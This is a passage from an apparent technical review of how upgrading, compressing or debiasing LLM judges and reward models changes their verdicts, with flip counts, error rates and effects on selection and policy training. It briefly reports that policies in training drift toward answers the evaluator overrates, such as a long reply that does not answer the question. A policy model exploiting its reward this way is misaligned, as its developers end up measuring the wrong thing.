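A newer model might grade differently because it knows more about the subject or has seen the work before. The newer Qwen model recognised 29% of the proposals it was tested on, and the older one recognised 12%. If knowledge explains the difference in scores, giving both versions the same information should reduce that difference.

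Zhang and Yang therefore added a short list of facts about each proposal to the prompt, such as the algorithm and datasets it would use. In a separate condition, they added a placebo of similar form, with general statements about the research area that contained no useful information about the proposal. The table shows the average difference between old and new scores, in standard deviations, for 80 proposals with Qwen and 48 with Gemma.

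| | Rubric only | With facts | With placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The facts reduced the difference slightly, but the placebo reduced it more. Without the placebo, the facts might have seemed to cause a small improvement that apparently came from having extra text in the prompt. The estimated effect of the facts' content was close to zero (95% confidence interval −0.19 to +0.01, where a positive value means real facts helped more than the placebo).

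Other kinds of knowledge could still help. A language model extracted the facts, which matched only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified. The researchers also tried lists of actual flaws, which matched 29%. These lists seemed to help with Qwen and Gemma. A preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect, but it covered only 33 proposals, too few to rule out a benefit as large as the original one.

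Guo removed the scores from each version's written critiques and had both versions rate the papers from the critiques alone. Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique lowered the acceptance rate by an average of 35 points, and the equivalent swap for Gemini lowered it by 51 points. After another model had rewritten the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the listed weaknesses against 30 of the papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 was therefore finding many more faults, not just penalising the same ones more heavily.

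That is a problem for the formula, which assumes that both versions make the same assessments and only combine them differently. Zhang and Yang acknowledge this and have some evidence of it. Where a score changed by at least a point, a language model compared the two versions' explanations. It classified them as the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these classifications against human ones.

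### Correct judgments lost in an upgrade

The proposals and papers have no answer key, so those experiments couldn't count negative flips. Search provides a better test because people have already graded how relevant many passages are to particular queries. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) used two such collections, from 2019 and 2020, with grades from 0 to 3. It changed only the model, keeping the prompts fixed and the temperature at 0.

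With one prompt, UMBRELA, the judge considers the query and passage and gives a grade. With the other, EXAM, the judge rates how well the passage answers each of a set of questions for the query, and a rule converts those ratings into a grade. The oldest model in each family wrote the questions, and its successors reused them. A negative flip here is a passage whose grade the older judge got exactly right and the newer one got wrong.

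| Model change | Prompt | Accuracy, 2019 | Accuracy, 2020 | Negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 → 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.2% → 53.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 → 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 44.8% → 52.2% | 52.9% → 54.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | UMBRELA | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% | 6.7% |
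| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | UMBRELA | 58.1% → 42.8% | 59.5% → 48.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | UMBRELA | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | EXAM | 39.0% → 45.1% | 50.4% → 51.4% | 11.5% |

Yu and colleagues describe some of these rates as shares of the older judge's correct grades, but the rates fit the accuracy figures only if they are shares of all passages. For Llama, 6.7% of grades went from right to wrong and 21.8% from wrong to right, and the difference of 15.1 points lies between the accuracy gains on the two collections. The losses are therefore larger when measured as shares of the older judge's correct grades. Llama 3.1 misgraded more than a quarter of the passages that Llama 3 had graded correctly, even though it was much more accurate overall. With UMBRELA, GPT-5 mini misgraded almost half of the passages that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

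Whether an upgrade helped could depend on the prompt. Moving to GPT-5 mini lowered accuracy by about 20 points with UMBRELA but raised it with EXAM. Qwen's accuracy with EXAM on the 2019 collection was 48% for version 2.5, 15% for version 3, and 56% for version 3.5.

Some of the smaller rates may partly reflect disagreement between reruns of the same judge. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that accuracy barely changed, but they didn't report how many individual grades changed. In Yorke's reruns, a judge's overall score stayed nearly constant while a fifth of its outcomes changed.

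To find out why correct grades were lost, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning in nearly 12,000 negative flips from its own model line. With UMBRELA, the most common explanation was that the newer judge had put too much weight on one aspect of the passage (31%). With EXAM, it was that the newer judge had applied too strict a standard for relevance (33%), and in another 18% of cases the final grade contradicted the judge's reasoning. They checked only 50 of these explanations by hand, so the percentages are rough.

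### Pairwise judges

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judge replacements on three datasets of answer pairs with human preference labels. The judges came from two series: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The researchers compared each judge with the next one in its series on each dataset, for a total of 18 McNemar tests.

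Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size produced a significant change after correction for the number of tests, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a more general set, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points.

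These results leave open whether the MiniMax verdicts changed. Yang and colleagues don't report how many verdicts flipped, and a McNemar test can't detect flips that cancel out, however many there are. The best MiniMax judge was right on 86% of PandaLM pairs, so it and its predecessor could have disagreed on almost 30% of them and still had nearly equal accuracy.

Switching to another company's model usually changes more decisions than upgrading within a family. On Zhang and Yang's proposals, turnover in the top 30% was 40% to 77% between families and 34% to 52% within them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges from three companies assess 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and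 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A low tau means that a judge's preferences differ from the voters', not necessarily that its verdicts are wrong.

### How far the results generalise

Across the studies, a newer model isn't reliably a better judge, and the same replacement can have different effects on different tasks. The Mistral version that gave nearly every proposal the same score worked normally on code review, where it gave its most common score to only 31% of items and still separated correct programs from faulty ones. The gap between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 was 52 points on random submissions to ICLR 2027, but 14 points on a small set of papers from the previous year. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's test of the same two versions.

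The studies disagree about direction, and they cover too few version changes to settle it. Zhang and Yang tested five within the same company, and *LLM Judges as Raters* tested another five. Guo's 11 comparisons used at most 24 papers each. Yu and colleagues covered 17 steps between neighbouring versions, but all on one kind of task, and Yang and colleagues covered three steps between four releases from one company. The same few model families appear repeatedly, so these aren't independent samples. Even if Zhang and Yang's five changes were a random sample of all upgrades, the single collapse among them would be compatible with a true collapse rate from about 1% to 70%.

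## Correcting a bias: intended and unintended changes

A developer who corrects an evaluator's preference for long answers wants some of its decisions to change, so churn close to zero means that the correction failed. High churn doesn't mean that the correction worked, because the decisions that changed may be ones that should have stayed the same. The developer therefore has to specify in advance which decisions should change (targeted items) and which should not (untargeted items), then count four outcomes.

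Suppose an evaluator gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right. In 100 of its 200 errors, it chose the worse answer because that answer was longer. These 100 pairs are the targeted ones. The other 900 pairs, including 100 errors with other causes, are untargeted.

| | First correction | Second correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted, changed | 60 | 5 |
| Targeted, unchanged | 40 | 95 |
| Untargeted, unchanged | 880 | 825 |
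| Untargeted, changed | 20 | 75 |
| Churn | 8% | 8% |
| Accuracy after | 84% | 84% |

Both corrections make 60 positive flips and 20 negative ones, so each raises accuracy by 4 points. The first fixes 60 length errors, while the second fixes only 5, along with 55 unrelated errors. If the second correction's 20 new errors all consist of choosing a longer, worse answer, length errors rise from 100 to 115, so the bias gets worse.

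With a judge, rerun disagreement of 5% would by itself change about 45 of the 900 untargeted verdicts.

### Error introduction and error correction

Separate flip rates for right and wrong decisions are useful here too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, call the share of right decisions that become wrong the error introduction rate, and the share of wrong decisions that become right the error correction rate:

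$$\text{error introduction rate}=\frac{N}{R+N}\qquad\text{error correction rate}=\frac{P}{P+W}$$

If accuracy starts at a, it changes by (1 − a) times the correction rate minus a times the introduction rate. For example, 80% accuracy stays the same if an intervention corrects 20% of the wrong decisions and introduces errors in 5% of the right ones.

Li and colleagues changed the input instead of the evaluator. They showed models images with a question and a fixed set of answers, then added a conclusion attributed to another source. When a software tool supposedly gave the wrong answer, Qwen3.5-4B changed 77% of its right answers. When the tool supposedly gave the right answer, the model corrected 92% of its wrong ones. The rates for d1-3B were 10% and 28%. A model can therefore have a low introduction rate because it changes few answers, right or wrong.

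*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both rates for a real correction. The study took pairs of answers to factual questions and added invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong answer in each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 394 of 500 pairs. The study then tested two corrections. One warned the judge about this bias in the prompt, and the other asked it to check its first verdict for bias and decide again.

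| | Warning in the prompt | Second look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors corrected | 62 of 106 (58.5%) | 28 of 106 (26.4%) |
| Errors introduced | 3 of 394 (0.8%) | 0 of 394 |
| Accuracy | 78.8% → 90.6% | 78.8% → 84.4% |

The accuracy figures imply the three new errors, because the 62 corrections alone would have raised accuracy to 91.2%. The second look fixed fewer errors because the judge often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

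The low introduction rates don't rule out overcorrection. The citation was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. To detect overcorrection, the test would also need pairs in which a genuine citation supports the better answer.

### Fine-tuning against length, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used human preferences to decide how much a correction should change. They first built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length:

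1. GPT-4o answered a question.
2. It rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer.
3. It rewrote that version to weaken the feature again.

The comparison was between the two rewritten versions, without the original, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. A reward model that never preferred the longer version would therefore also be wrong about some pairs.

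To correct four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on 1,500 preference pairs, 500 for each of three features. They took ordinary pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, keeping the chosen answer as the preferred one. The table below shows the effects. Its last two columns are not in the paper but are calculated from the paper's figures.

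| Feature | Share preferring the version with more of it | Fall in disagreement with people | Least share of flips towards people's choice | Least share of flips away from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 60.1% → 45.2% | 3.6 points | 9% | 6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% → 23% | 15.1 points | 20% | 5% |
| Vagueness | 61% → 38.5% | 17.9 points | 20% | 2% |

The training closed a little over half of the gap between the reward models and people for length, and about nine tenths of it for jargon. But a reward model can prefer longer answers as often as people do and still prefer them in different comparisons. The preference for longer answers fell by 14.9 points, so at least 14.9% of decisions flipped. Each flip either ended a disagreement with the human majority or created one, and the disagreement rate fell by only 3.6 points. If both figures cover the same pairs, at least 5.6% of decisions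 went from agreeing with people to disagreeing. The real numbers could be much higher, but Bharadwaj and colleagues published only averages, not a count of flips.

Two of the separate corrections trained for single features seem to have overcorrected. The reward models had preferred structured answers, such as lists, about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often. After the correction, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Both increases could be due to chance. The published confidence intervals treat the decisions before and after correction as separate samples, although they concern the same pairs of answers. Calculating a paired interval would require the number of decisions that changed.

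Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average after the joint correction. On 2,985 pairs, that is roughly 27 more negative flips than positive ones, a difference that could come from 27 flips in total or from several hundred. It is also unclear whether the new errors were related to length, jargon or vagueness.

Some of the improvement after a correction may come from additional training alone. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tested this by training a second copy of each reward model on as much ordinary preference data as the first copy received in targeted data. For the reward model FsfairX, the targeted data raised accuracy on a test of superficially appealing answers from 70.2% to 77.8%, but ordinary data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain was not specific to the correction. These figures are again averages, so the two copies may have fixed different errors.

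### Correcting scores without retraining

The simplest correction for length subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score, such as 0.001 per character, without changing the model. If one answer is 500 characters longer than the other, this penalty reverses the decision whenever the longer answer leads by less than 0.5, whether or not the longer answer is better.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted a more selective method. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with a superficial feature, such as length or the number of exclamation marks. When the reward model scored a new answer, they set each of these neurons to its median value, so that it no longer carried information about that answer. They changed fewer than 2% of the neurons.

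The test for side effects splits RewardBench into pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A bias toward longer answers raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second. The published percentages match groups of 885 and 1,210 pairs, so they can be converted into the net number of correct decisions gained or lost.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter |
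| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | −15 | +87 |
| FsfairX | Length regression | −15 | +97 |
| FsfairX | Neuron method | +1 | +1 |
| GRM 2B | Length penalty | −16 | +20 |
| GRM 2B | Length regression | +6 | −12 |
| GRM 2B | Neuron method | +2 | +1 |

Length regression estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts that part.

Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron method as avoiding the trade-off between the two groups, but in these results it does so by having almost no net effect on length errors. We can't tell from their averages whether it changed hardly any decisions or changed many that cancelled out. We can count the flips for the length penalty, because it can only move a decision towards the shorter answer and so no flips cancel within a group. For FsfairX, there were exactly 15 negative and 87 positive flips.

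RewardBench makes it easy to get an exchange that looks this good. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. A length penalty therefore favors the correct answer more often than the wrong one there, and it could do much worse on prompts that need long answers.

A second benchmark, RM-Bench, presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. FsfairX's overall accuracy on it stayed at 71.3% after length regression. But accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer had the more elaborate style, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the worse answer did. Length regression had replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with roughly the opposite bias, and at least 20% of decisions must have flipped.

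### Ignoring some edits and responding to others

A judge that always gives the same verdict can't be swayed by length or formatting, but it is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit changes nothing relevant and change it when an edit alters what the judge is supposed to assess. They prove that a judge's result on one of these two tests places no limit on its result on the other.

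The researchers tested this on judgments of whether scientific claims go further than the evidence supports. Some edits widened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others stated it more confidently, for instance by removing "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses. Three people who didn't know which version was edited decided whether each edit made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed. Seven judges then gave graded verdicts, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

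On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of relevant ones. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of relevant edits. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of irrelevant edits, but this is less impressive because it changed its verdict on only 9.3% of relevant ones. The judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim (38.3%) than when it made a claim more confident (26.2%), and least often when it removed a hedge.

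These results describe seven existing judges on one kind of task, and a different cut-off would have raised one figure and lowered the other. They don't measure the effect of a correction, but a developer could do that by running both tests before and after one. If a judge told to ignore length then keeps its verdict more often when someone pads an answer, the correction may have worked, or the judge may have become less responsive to all edits. In the second case, it would also keep its verdict more often after relevant edits.

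### Deciding which changes were intended

All these counts require someone to decide which verdicts should change, and people often disagree about that. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so only about 16% of the length pairs were unanimous, compared with 57% for vagueness. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, although here they could also vote for a tie. The human preference rate of 33.7% for longer answers is therefore an unreliable target. When a reward model changes its verdict on a pair that people split two to one, it is hard to say whether the change was a success or a side effect.

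Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with length. They planned to include two kinds of edit that lengthened a claim without changing its meaning, but dropped both because agreement on each fell below the 75% they had required in advance. Part of the problem was that the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. After they removed such phrases, one of the three annotators still thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Dropping disputed items makes the remaining results more reliable, but it also removes the cases where a length correction is most likely to be controversial.

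Collecting more verdicts from the evaluator doesn't help. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider a common correction that treats the judge's apparent margin as a difference in quality plus a bias:

$$\text{margin} = (\theta_A-\theta_B)+c\,(x_A-x_B)$$

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as elaboration, and c is the strength of the bias. Suppose A is elaborate (x = 1), B is plain (x = 0), and the judge favors A by a margin of 1. A may be better by 1 with no bias (c = 0), or the answers may be equally good with a bias of 1 (c = 1). Adding any number to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so no number of comparisons can tell the two explanations apart.

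The correction gets around this by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated. If elaborate answers really tend to be better, it removes some of the effect of quality along with the bias. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. The correction helped on LLMBar's misleading pairs but hurt on two datasets that were more ordinary.

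There are two proposed ways to get the missing information. One is to check the correction against at least ten answers with trusted labels and use it only if it improves agreement with those labels. The other is to have the judge compare plain and elaborate versions of the same content. If the elaboration adds nothing of value, the two versions are equally good and any preference must come from the bias, but the annotators couldn't agree on whether elaboration adds value.

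## Effects on answer selection and policy training

The effect of a flip between two nearly equal answers depends on how the developer uses the scores. The flip can change what a user reads, reverse a training example or have almost no effect.

### One near-tie in three uses

Suppose a language model writes four answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them 2.1 (A), 2.0 (B), 0.9 (C) and −1.0 (D). An update to the reward model then swaps the scores of A and B and leaves the other two unchanged. A and B differ by 0.1 both before and after the update, so under the Bradley-Terry formula a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time.

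In best-of-n selection, the developer returns the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k}\; r(x,y_k)$$

The user therefore gets B instead of A. The two may be equally good, but the text is different.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer records A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, and discards the scores. The loss for the pair is

$$L=\log(1+e^{-h}),\qquad h=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right]$$

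Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before training, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Training moves the policy's weights in the direction that lowers L fastest:

$$-\nabla L=\frac{\beta}{1+e^{h}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, h is 0, so the factor in front is β/2 for every pair. Swapping the two labels exactly reverses the direction of the update, so training favours B over A. The reward scores don't appear in the formula, so a pair with a margin of 0.1 gets the same weight as one with a margin of 5.

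The flip has less effect if the developer pairs the best of the four answers with the worst. D is then the rejected answer both before and after the update, and only the chosen answer changes.

Reinforcement learning can use the scores themselves. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its score compared with the rest of the group:

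$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation. Leaving aside some safeguards, the update to the weights is the average of aᵢ∇log π(yᵢ | x), so training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

| Answer | Score, old → new | Advantage, old → new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.1 → 2.0 | 0.88 → 0.80 |
| B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 0.80 → 0.88 |
| C | 0.9 → 0.9 | −0.08 → −0.08 |
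| D | −1.0 → −1.0 | −1.60 → −1.60 |

Training still pushes the policy towards both A and B, almost as strongly as before.

Dividing by s is one exception, because it magnifies small gaps when the whole group is nearly tied. If the scores were 2.10, 2.00, 2.05 and 2.05, the advantages of A and B would be 1.41 and −1.41, and swapping A's and B's scores would swap their advantages. A pass mark is another exception, because it also magnifies small gaps. If the developer gives a reward of 1 to answers that score above 2.05 and 0 to the rest, the update lowers A's advantage from 1.73 to −0.58.

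Adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, although it could change many decisions at a fixed pass mark. For the same reason, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, a judge that gives every answer in a group the same score doesn't help GRPO rank them.

Random label flips have little effect over a whole training run. If 4% of the labels on a set of similar pairs reverse at random, 96% of the pairs still push the policy in the original direction and 4% push against it, so the net push is 92% as strong. If the flips all favoured the longer answer, their effects would add up and push the policy toward longer answers.

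### Choosing from 64 solutions

Shewale and colleagues measured how often a flip at the top of a ranking matters in answer selection. They collected 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems, half from an easy set (GSM8K) and half from a harder one (MATH-500). The original and compressed versions of a reward model then each chose the best solution from the same 64.

NF4 compression left the Llama 1B reward model's accuracy almost unchanged, with 60 negative flips and 59 positive ones, but the compressed model chose a different solution from the original on 50.3% of the problems. Some of these changes were arbitrary because several solutions sometimes tied for first place. The model's scores are 16-bit numbers, and the 64 solutions to a problem had only 32 to 39 different scores. Excluding choices that depended on a tie, the two versions disagreed on 34.5% of the problems, though the final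 answer changed on only 4.5%.

The table covers all six combinations tested. The third column excludes ties. The churn figures for the two GRM rows come from half of the RewardBench pairs. The last column is the original's accuracy on the maths problems minus the compressed version's.

| Reward model and method | RewardBench churn | Different solution | Different final answer | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
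| GRM 2B, NF4 | 3.4% | 14.6% | 2.6% | −0.1 points |
| GRM 2B, INT4 rounding | 5.4% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 1B, NF4 | 4.0% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 0.8 points |
| Llama 1B, GPTQ | 9.2% | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3 0.6B, NF4 | 6.8% | 47.7% | 7.1% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3 0.6B, INT4 rounding | 12.3% | 65.7% | 9.6% | 1.2 points |

The chosen solution changed four to nine times as often as a RewardBench decision. A RewardBench decision is between two answers, which often differ clearly in quality, but the top solution out of 64 is likely to be nearly tied with the next. The choice therefore changes more often when there are more candidates. For Llama 1B with NF4, the share of problems with a different choice, including ties, rose from 32.6% with 8 candidates to 50.3% with 64.

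The share of final answers that change depends on the task. With the same reward model, 7.2% changed on the harder problems and 1.8% on the easier ones. Unlike these problems, an essay or a letter has no final number that two different texts could share.

Shewale and colleagues conclude that RewardBench churn ranks the six combinations better than the loss of RewardBench accuracy does. The rank correlation with the share of changed selections was 0.89 for churn and 0.77 for accuracy loss. The published figures imply that this whole difference comes from Llama 1B with NF4, which ranks third by that share, second by churn and first by accuracy loss. The six combinations also involve only three reward models.

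### When changed selections do harm

The new selections were not clearly worse. None of the accuracy losses in the table is distinguishable from zero. When a larger reward model compared the solutions on which the two Llama versions disagreed, it preferred the original version's choice 49.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The larger model is from the same family, so it may share their errors.

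In a separate test with 16 candidate solutions for each of 2,319 problems, NF4 compression of four small reward models changed the selected solution from right to wrong in 104 cases and from wrong to right in 80 (p = 0.09). Shewale and colleagues consider it unresolved whether compression does harm, since the data are also compatible with a small loss of accuracy.

Harm was easier to detect when the wrong solutions were persuasive. For 1,260 maths problems, another language model wrote three wrong but convincing solutions to compete with one correct solution. The smallest reward model chose a wrong one on 5.9% of the problems before compression and on 10.5% after INT4 rounding. But the effect depended on both the evaluator and the compression method:

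| Evaluator | Method | Negative flips | Positive flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four small Skywork reward models | INT4 rounding | 146 | 54 |
| Four small Skywork reward models | NF4 | 73 | 35 |
| Two GRM reward models | INT4 rounding | 51 | 31 |
| Two GRM reward models | NF4 | 13 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | NF4 | 73 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B judge | NF4 | 61 | 125 |

The judges' rows count comparisons between the correct solution and one wrong solution, and the other rows count selections from all four solutions. NF4 compression made the Skywork models and the Qwen judge more likely to choose a wrong solution, and the GRM models and the Mistral judge less likely to. The average margin on RewardBench shrank in every case, including those where compression helped, so it did not reveal this difference. The identical counts for the Skywork models and the Qwen judge are a coincidence.

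### Disagreement that grows during training

During training, a policy changes its answers to raise its reward, so it may find answers that the evaluator overrates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in reward models that started with almost the same accuracy.

In one experiment, five language models were trained from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and each was turned into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant and writing news summaries that match the article. Accuracy barely varied within each group of 25. For the largest size on the assistant task, it averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

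On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models with different original seeds nevertheless picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, at every size. Each reward model also gave the answers it picked higher scores than the other reward models did, and this gap was wider between reward models built on different original models. Making the models larger didn't remove the gap.

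Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies to maximise

$$E[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Policy training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five answers to each test prompt and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement between the reward models fell as training went on, especially when the penalty was weak.

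The largest of these reward models had only 3 billion parameters, so the exact figures are out of date. But the result raises a problem for any measurement of churn on a fixed set of pairs, because if a developer replaces the evaluator halfway through training, the old and new evaluators will disagree more on the answers the policy is then writing than on those it wrote at the start. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that agreement on a fixed set of stories doesn't establish that a judge's preferences are reliable on the answers a policy writes later.

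Agreement doesn't guarantee quality either. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every reward model in a group gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

### Agreement between reward models as a predictor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Their design also gives the best available evidence on churn. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and measured the accuracy of the other nine against it. An error was therefore a pair on which two reward models disagreed, so one minus the accuracy is the churn between them.

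They used each reward model both for best-of-n selection and for training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured the result as a share of the possible gain:

$$\text{share of gain}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average score from the reward model treated as ground truth, π₀ is the starting policy, π* is the policy trained with that reward model, and π is the policy trained with the other reward model. If π₀ scores 1.0, π* scores 3.0 and π scores 2.5, the share is 75%.

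The rank correlation between agreement and the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Lower churn was therefore only loosely associated with better results, and reward models with similar agreement could lead to quite different policies.

This result gives some support for using churn to predict changes in a policy, but the reward models in the experiment differed because of random label errors. An ordinary update, such as a new base model or a bias correction, may instead shift decisions in a consistent direction. The 90 pairings also all came from the same ten models. The experiment measured only average scores, so a policy could write very different answers without changing its score.

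Accuracy against ordinary labels also predicts answer selection much better than it predicts the results of policy training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers, and the average results on seven tests correlated at 0.87 with scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the worst ones, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. The exceptions were reward models built on a different language model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these produced much weaker policies despite top benchmark scores. Replacing a reward model with a more accurate one from another model family could therefore lead to a worse policy.

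### Large effects without any flips

An update can also change the course of training without reversing a single decision. Each flip depends on which of two answers scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the variance of the rewards for a policy's own answers to a prompt:

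$$\mathrm{Var}[r]=\tfrac12\,E\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here y and y′ are two answers sampled independently from the policy, so the variance is half the average squared margin between them. If the variance is small, all the advantages before any rescaling are small, and the policy barely learns. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to Var⁻¹ᐟ³. Cutting the variance to an eighth would double this lower bound.

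The experiment tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. Five other reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. The seventh was a copy of the ground-truth model that ranked all answers in the same order but gave them closer scores. The table shows four of these seven reward models, after rescaling to make their variances comparable.

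| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The policy trained on the squeezed reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. Churn between the true reward and the squeezed one is zero, but switching from one to the other would still produce a different policy after the same amount of training. Early in training, a policy trained on a less accurate reward model outperformed the one trained on the true reward. That advantage didn't last, because the policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner, and longer training could make them worse.

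The comparison covered five trained reward models and one perfectly accurate reward with deliberately low variance. Across these six, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Six is a small sample, and including the perfectly accurate reward made accuracy look less useful than it would among ordinary reward models.

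This may matter for compressed reward models, since INT4 rounding shrank the smallest model's margins by about 40%. If every margin shrank by 40%, the variance would fall to 36% of its old value. GRPO would cancel this by dividing by the standard deviation, and developers using other algorithms could rescale the rewards. Neither method helps if some margins shrink much more than others.

The top two rows also show that a benchmark can be misleading. The reward model trained on other models' answers scores 13 points higher on the usual kind of test pair but 7 points lower on answers that the policy writes. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models worked poorly for training policies.

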